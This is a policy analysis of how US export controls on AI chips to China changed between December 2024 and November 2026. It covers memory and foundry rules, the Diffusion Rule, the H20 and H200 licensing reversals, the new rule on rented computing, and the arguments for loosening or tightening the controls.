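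The agency needs separate indicators for separate aims. CSIS lists three for the 2022 controls, which were to limit China's AI and supercomputing, stop it from making its own advanced chips, and stop it from making its own chipmaking machines. A single verdict on "the controls" would hide a split result like the one AI Frontiers found. BIS could use indicators like these, though the exact values are only examples:

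- Chinese output of AI chips without foreign silicon or memory, in H100-equivalents. If this reaches 5% of Nvidia's output in 2028, substitution is going much faster than Epoch AI expects.
- The price, speed and access limits of the best Chinese models. If Chinese companies serve their best models as cheaply and widely as American ones by the end of 2027, the delay explanation has failed where its effects should appear first.
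- The share of exported chips that inspectors cannot find when they check a random sample. If it is above 10%, officials should improve enforcement before they conclude anything about the rule itself.
- The chips behind each leading Chinese model's main training run. A top model trained entirely on Chinese chips would show that substitution had spread from serving to training.
- The number of months between the best American and Chinese models. If it is still under seven at the end of 2027, despite a wider chip gap and less distillation, the premise is probably wrong.

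The agency also has to decide in advance how to calculate each number. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three ways to turn test scores into a lag. Suppose the best American model scores 100 in January, a new one scores 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 108 in October. The Chinese model is three months behind the July model, which is slightly better, and nine months behind the January model, which is worse. If American progress was steady in between, the United States reached 108 in late May, and the lag is a little over four months. scaling01 prefers this kind of smooth line, which seems sensible. An official who could choose the method afterwards could report any of the three lags.

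Some of the data does not exist yet. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its compute unless companies that sell or rent compute have to identify their customers.

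## Revising chip export controls, 2024 to 2026

Between December 2024 and November 2026, the US government changed its chip controls at least 12 times, or about once every two months. Some changes closed gaps that engineers or investigators had found, some loosened the controls during trade talks with China, and some followed a scandal at home. The table covers the main rounds of changes. "Time known" is the time from the first clear public sign of the problem to the change.

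| Change | What officials had learned | Time known | New rule | New problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024, memory | Huawei's AI chips relied on foreign HBM | 14 months | Licence for HBM sold separately | Huawei had stockpiled; the H20 could still carry HBM into China |
| January 2025, AI Diffusion Rule | Chips could reach China through other countries | 15 months | Worldwide licences and national caps | Allies and companies protested; BIS dropped it in May |
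| January 2025, chip factories | TSMC had made dies that ended up with Huawei | 3 months | Factories must presume that advanced chips are restricted | Some chip designers abroad could still get around the presumption |
| April 2025, H20 | Its fast memory suited it to running models | 17 months | Licence required by letter | Nvidia lost stock and orders |
| Summer 2025, H20 again | Nothing new about the chip | None | Licences granted | Beijing discouraged purchases |
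| January 2026, H200 | Nothing new about the chip | None | Case-by-case licences | Few chips shipped for months |
| November 2026, rented computing | Chinese companies trained models on chips abroad | 3 years | Licences for data centres that serve them | Data centres inside the United States stay outside the rule |

### Memory and chip factories

Huawei could get dies from Chinese factories or TSMC, but it had no good Chinese source of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which came from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. BIS had treated HBM in a chip design as a warning sign since October 2023, but exporters could keep selling HBM to China for another 14 months.

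The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), an interim final rule, ended those sales that December. It requires a licence for any memory stack whose speed divided by its area exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3 can move about 819 gigabytes per second and covers about 110 square millimetres, so its ratio is about 7.4. A manufacturer would have to cut the stack's speed by almost three quarters to avoid the licence requirement, which would leave it of little use in an AI chip. This margin is much safer than the one BIS left with the H20.

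The memory rule had a different gap. It covered memory sold separately but not memory already inside a finished processor, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20, which had 96 gigabytes. This distinction may have made sense, since BIS was trying to stop China from making AI chips as well as from buying them. But a Chinese company that wanted fast memory for running models could still get it by buying H20s.

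The same package added 140 companies to the Entity List, which names buyers who need a licence for American goods. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* says the package offered exemptions to countries such as Japan and the Netherlands if they adopted matching controls.

BIS moved faster on chip factories. In October 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI chip and found a die from TSMC. By 16 January 2025 BIS had responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Factories now had to presume that any advanced logic chip was a restricted data-centre chip unless, for example, BIS had approved the designer. Previously they had relied on what customers told them. Even so, Huawei had allegedly obtained more than 2 million dies by the time BIS responded.

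### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its most ambitious chip rule. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) replaced the list of restricted destinations with rules covering every country. It let eighteen close allies buy AI chips fairly freely, kept China and other embargoed countries cut off, and capped sales to most of the rest, about 120 countries. It also restricted exports of the weights (learned parameters) of the most advanced closed AI models.

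The standard cap was 790 million TPP per country through 2027, or about 49,900 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its published answers about the caps that chips sold under an ordinary licence counted against the host country's total, while a company with a special approved status had its own allocation.

The Diffusion Rule addressed the real problem of chips reaching China through third countries. BIS had recognised this problem in October 2023 and extended its chip limits to more than 40 of those countries. But the rule also capped chip exports to countries where nobody had shown much smuggling, and governments that considered themselves friends of the United States resented being placed in the second tier.

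Companies were due to start complying on 15 May. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) sent BIS its comments on 15 April, and four weeks later BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement. When asked about the replacement in July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress "I don't think the rule is worth replacing", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

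BIS did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026, so it remained in the regulations for 18 months without being in force. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that parts of the rule had written earlier BIS guidance into law, and that companies could not tell whether those parts still applied. BIS also did not learn whether the caps would have worked, because they never operated.

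### The H20 ban and its reversal

The letter that stopped H20 sales in April 2025 finally dealt with memory in finished chips. Nvidia told investors that the letter covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory speed, link speed or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. SemiAnalysis had pointed out the H20's strength about 17 months earlier.

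The ban lasted about three months. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had assured it that it would get licences, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the change to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

The government published no finding that the H20 had become less useful for AI since April, and taking a share of the revenue does not reduce a chip's military usefulness. A defender of the deal could reply that magnets also matter to security. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which are a crucial input for American weapons, according to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026). Officials may therefore have accepted a smaller risk to reduce a larger one. If so, they should have said how large they thought each risk was.

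Beijing then held down H20 sales, much as the ban would have. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025.

A second reversal followed that autumn. In September BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to their majority-owned subsidiaries, which made it harder to buy through a related firm. China responded with broad limits on rare earth exports, though Tan notes that it was also responding to American tariffs. The two governments then suspended both measures in a one-year truce.

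### The opening to H200 sales

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100. It calculates 6.7 times as fast as the H20 and reads memory about 20% faster than the H20 does, so allowing its sale was a much larger concession than allowing sales of the H20.

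The rule followed on 15 January 2026. BIS would now consider licences case by case, instead of presuming denial, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second (Federal Register, 2026). The rule finally included memory speed in a published limit for finished AI chips, though it loosened the controls. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000, is just under both limits. BIS seems to have based these limits on existing products, as it did with the A100 in 2022.

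This time, though, Nvidia cannot design a new chip to fit under the line, because the policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. An exporter also has to meet several conditions:

- Its shipments of the chip to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers.
- The sales may not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
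- An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment.
- The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and the application must list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

The cap on shipments is looser than it sounds. If Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s in the United States, it could ship 1 million to China. Those chips would provide more computing power than Huawei's entire 2026 output, which Epoch AI estimates at 880,000 H100-equivalents.

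BIS also still presumed it would deny licences to Chinese-owned companies outside China, so Alibaba, oddly, had a better chance of a licence for a data centre in Hangzhou than for one in Malaysia.

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, reportedly including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but no chips had arrived. On 14 July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports". He also called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). He had given Congress a confidential list of applications, so the public knew roughly how many companies had licences but not how many chips the licences covered. American paperwork was probably only part of the reason for the delay. Tan describes Beijing's response to the H200 as lukewarm and says that the Chinese government required the country's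 technology companies to use more domestic chips.

Sales then rose quickly. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in its third quarter. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips, or about 9% of Huawei's output for the year, measured in H100-equivalents. But on 17 November Nvidia told investors that it was no longer shipping the chips and left further sales out of its forecast. The new policy had then been in place for ten months, and sales had been substantial in only one quarter.

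### What officials knew about rented computing

Chinese companies that could not buy H100 chips could still rent access to them over the internet. BIS had decided in 2009 that supplying computing power this way was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). That reading was sensible when customers mostly rented ordinary servers, but it left a serious gap once BIS banned the sale of such chips to China in October 2022.

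CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* mentions that iFlytek, a Chinese AI company on the Entity List, rented access to A100s through third parties. In October 2023, BIS asked the public how to deal with rented computing. The House of Representatives passed a bill on it in 2024, but the bill stalled in the Senate.

By the time BIS acted, Chinese companies were already renting chips on a large scale. Tan reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and that Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000. These deals were legal, but Tan notes that BIS could have added rental conditions to its chip export licences without a new law and chose not to.

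Smuggling added to the concern about Southeast Asia. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about a million chips. Part of their evidence is that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records to China. They acknowledge that China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it sends them, and that the figures include ordinary servers. They infer that many are AI servers because prices on the routes through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000. This is good evidence of a large indirect trade but weaker evidence for any particular number of chips. The three work at SemiAnalysis, which sells this kind of data.

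### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Anyone who exports a restricted AI chip, or passes it on abroad, now needs a licence if they know it will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule counts a company as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. It treats companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran, the same way. BIS will consider applications case by case.

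"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. For H100s, the sum is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data centre can therefore supply Chinese companies with about 760 H100s before anyone needs a licence. For Blackwell chips, which have more than twice the TPP, the limit is below 380. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips would be at least six times the limit.

DeepSeek's training runs give a sense of what fits below the limit. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s with a total TPP of about 32 million, well above the limit. But 758 H800s would stay under it and could do the same 2.788 million chip-hours of work in about five months. The 512 H800s used to turn V3 into R1 had a total TPP of only 8.1 million, so a Chinese company could still rent enough computing power for that step without a licence.

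The rule also requires a licence when a data centre that bought its chips for local customers starts renting them to Chinese customers above the limit. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit just by dividing a large cluster between two buildings.

Existing services got a transition period:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
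| 21 December 2026 | Last day to finish qualifying shipments already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit need a licence to continue |

After the 90 days, an operator that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions", meaning it may not be able to buy more American chips.

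BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shop or social network shows each user. It considers these less dangerous than other AI. But the same chips can also train a language model, so the exemption depends on the data centre's operator knowing what its customer uses them for.

Exporters now need a licence to send AI chips to any buyer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS thinks chips are especially likely to be diverted from these countries. Sales to companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports them. BIS can add more countries, and it warns that those that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status under American export rules.

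The rule also tightens the January 2025 factory rule by making it harder for some foreign chip designers to overcome the presumption that their advanced chips are restricted.

The effects on trade came quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks suspended loans for related projects. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) gives the firm's estimate that $12.58 billion of cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule. Some of this business may return once companies have licences.

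### From the chip to its use

Over these two years BIS gradually changed what it controlled. In 2022 and 2023 it restricted chips by their speed, and in December 2024 it added one of their components. The Diffusion Rule limited the total computing power in a country. The H200 rule put conditions on the buyer and the quantity, and the November 2026 rule depends on who uses chips that someone else has bought.

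Each step brought the rule closer to the concern behind it, which is what certain users might do with the chips. A limit on use also blocks fewer harmless sales, since a Malaysian hospital and a Chinese AI developer may want the same chip.

However, a chip's use is much harder to check than its speed. An exporter has to investigate a renter's ultimate parent company, which may be hidden behind several shell companies. Tan adds that customers can hide their location and spread a training run over several clusters. A company that rented 700 H100s from each of five unconnected data centres could stay under the limit at every one. Cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what their customers run, partly to protect privacy.

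The new limit also has two weaknesses that BIS had already encountered in its older limits. It measures computing power but not memory speed, so 758 H200s count the same as 758 H100s, although they read memory about 43% faster. It will also become weaker as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a renter just below the limit in November 2028 could train a model that today would take eight times the limit, or about 6,100 H100s. BIS can change the number easily, but the rule's summary gives no date for reviewing it.

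The largest gap is inside the United States. A sale to an American data centre is not an export, so Chinese companies can still rent chips there. Nanos and colleagues point out that these companies can even build their own data centres there and use them from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House but is not yet law, would let BIS regulate this remote use. Tan thinks Chinese companies have preferred Southeast Asia because American agencies can gather intelligence more easily in the United States, but some may accept that risk now that Southeast Asia is restricted.

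### Technical evidence and politics

One way to separate the two kinds of change is to ask whether officials could point to a new fact about chips, buyers or leaks. They could for the memory rule, the factory rule and the April 2025 letter on the H20. They had no such fact for the reversal on the H20, the decision to allow H200 exports, or the suspension of the rule on subsidiaries, which came while companies were still buying through related firms. These three changes were bargains, though they may have been good ones.

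The Diffusion Rule is a mixed case. Chips leaking through third countries justified some kind of control, but the decision to drop the rule came from a new administration that wanted to promote exports and had heard protests from companies and allies.

The November 2026 rule was based on technical evidence, but its timing was political. The week before, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the treasury secretary accused the Commerce Department, which had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, of acting late against the company. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

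The announcement of the rule reflects this dispute unusually openly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, although writing export controls is BIS's job. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* observed that the rule could help the department answer its critics. *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the government put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List a week later.

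In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years". He was right that this had gone on for years. Officials had the evidence they needed by 2024 at the latest, so better monitoring alone would not have produced an earlier rule.

### The case for loosening

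People who favour selling more chips to China generally accept that AI matters to security. They argue that China will get computing power from somewhere, and that the United States is better off if it comes from Nvidia. Chinese developers who write software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch. Lutnick said in 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The sales also take orders from Huawei, fund research at American companies, and let Washington threaten to cut off the supply.

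This case is stronger if no rapid jump to superintelligence is near, because a few years' lead in computing power would then gain little, while a strong Huawei could compete with Nvidia for decades. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, argued in August 2025 that predictions of such a jump had proved wrong and that the leading models were performing at similar levels.

Tan adds reasons for restraint on rented computing. American agencies may learn about Chinese AI from what Chinese companies do on American clouds. Suddenly cutting off access is more useful as a threat than as a routine measure, since the government can do it only once. And data centres in Southeast Asia may turn to Chinese chips if American ones come with too many conditions, although China has few to export for now.

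Whether Nvidia's sales to China take orders from Huawei depends on how short of chips China is. Suppose Chinese companies want 100 units of computing power a year and Huawei can make 30. If Nvidia sells them 50, Huawei still sells all 30 and China has 80. Nvidia would have to sell more than 70 before Huawei lost any orders. Evidence from 2026, including Moonshot's dependence on rented chips and DeepSeek's difficulty in buying enough, suggests that China's chip supply is still far short of demand.

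Beijing has also protected Huawei by telling companies to buy from it. This weakens the argument that sales will keep China dependent, but it also suggests that the Chinese government takes the danger of dependence seriously, so the argument has some merit.

The premise about timing is risky, because Bengio and colleagues do not rule out a dramatic acceleration by 2030. In its own rule, the administration now warns that advanced models could help develop weapons of mass destruction, which is hard to reconcile with a relaxed view of the next few years.

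### The case for tightening

Advocates of stricter controls argue that because AI developers worldwide want more chips than factories can make, a chip sold to China is often one that an American company or an ally does not get. The H200 rule reflects the same concern by requiring exporters to show that American customers will not have to wait.

Imported H200s can greatly increase China's supply of AI computing power because Huawei's chips are less powerful than H200s and its total output is small. By Epoch AI's estimates, the average AI chip that Huawei makes in 2026 has about 59% of the computing power of an H100 (880,000 ÷ 1.5 million). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* also objects to H200 sales because they give China high-end chips it could not otherwise get and help it build better models.

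According to Tan, the main argument for restricting rentals is that banning a sale makes little sense if the buyer can rent the same chip. Rentals also weaken Washington's bargaining position in trade talks, because a company renting 15,000 Blackwell chips in Japan has less reason to want a licence for H200s.

Tighter rules achieve little without enforcement, though. If a million restricted chips have already reached China, catching smugglers may do more than another limit on exports. Retaliation can also do serious harm, as China's rare-earth restrictions showed in 2025.

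For now the case for tightening seems stronger, because China is short of chips and American sales mostly add to its supply. The case for loosening would grow if Huawei could meet most Chinese demand, because American sales would then mainly replace Chinese ones and a ban would mainly give Huawei customers. Officials could track the share of Chinese demand that Chinese-made chips can meet and use it to judge when to loosen the controls.

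### The costs of frequent change

Companies make plans that last much longer than the rules do. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia under contracts of five to seven years. At the recent pace, the US government would change its chip controls about 30 times during a five-year contract. Operators who signed before November 2026 could point to BIS's own opinions that renting was legal. Morrison Foerster calls some of the new rule's statements about the legal status of earlier deals "contestable".

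A company can also lose money when the rules become looser. Nvidia expected heavy charges after the H20 letter in April. It had permission to sell again in July, but a company cannot get back factory slots it gave up three months earlier.

The sequence of US policy changes has been confusing for allies. The United States proposed caps for most of the world in January 2025, abandoned them in May, loosened its controls on the United Arab Emirates in July 2026, and in November imposed licence requirements on five countries, including its close partner Singapore. A government that wanted to write matching rules would have had trouble knowing what to match. BIS needs such governments to check data centres and stop smugglers because it cannot easily do so on foreign soil.

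BIS has also given itself more work than it can easily do. Tan cites government auditors' assessments that it was already overstretched by checking hardware exports, and it now has to review remote users as well. BIS also seems to have underestimated the paperwork. It expected the H200 rule to bring 100 more applications a year and to add 28.3 hours of work for applicants in total. This gives a company about 17 minutes per application to document American supply, factory capacity, security and remote users.

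Frequent changes also make the effect of each rule harder to measure. If developers need about a year to turn chips into a model, the Hopper chips that Nvidia delivered in autumn 2026 will start to improve Chinese models in late 2027, at about the same time that the November rule should start to hold those models back.
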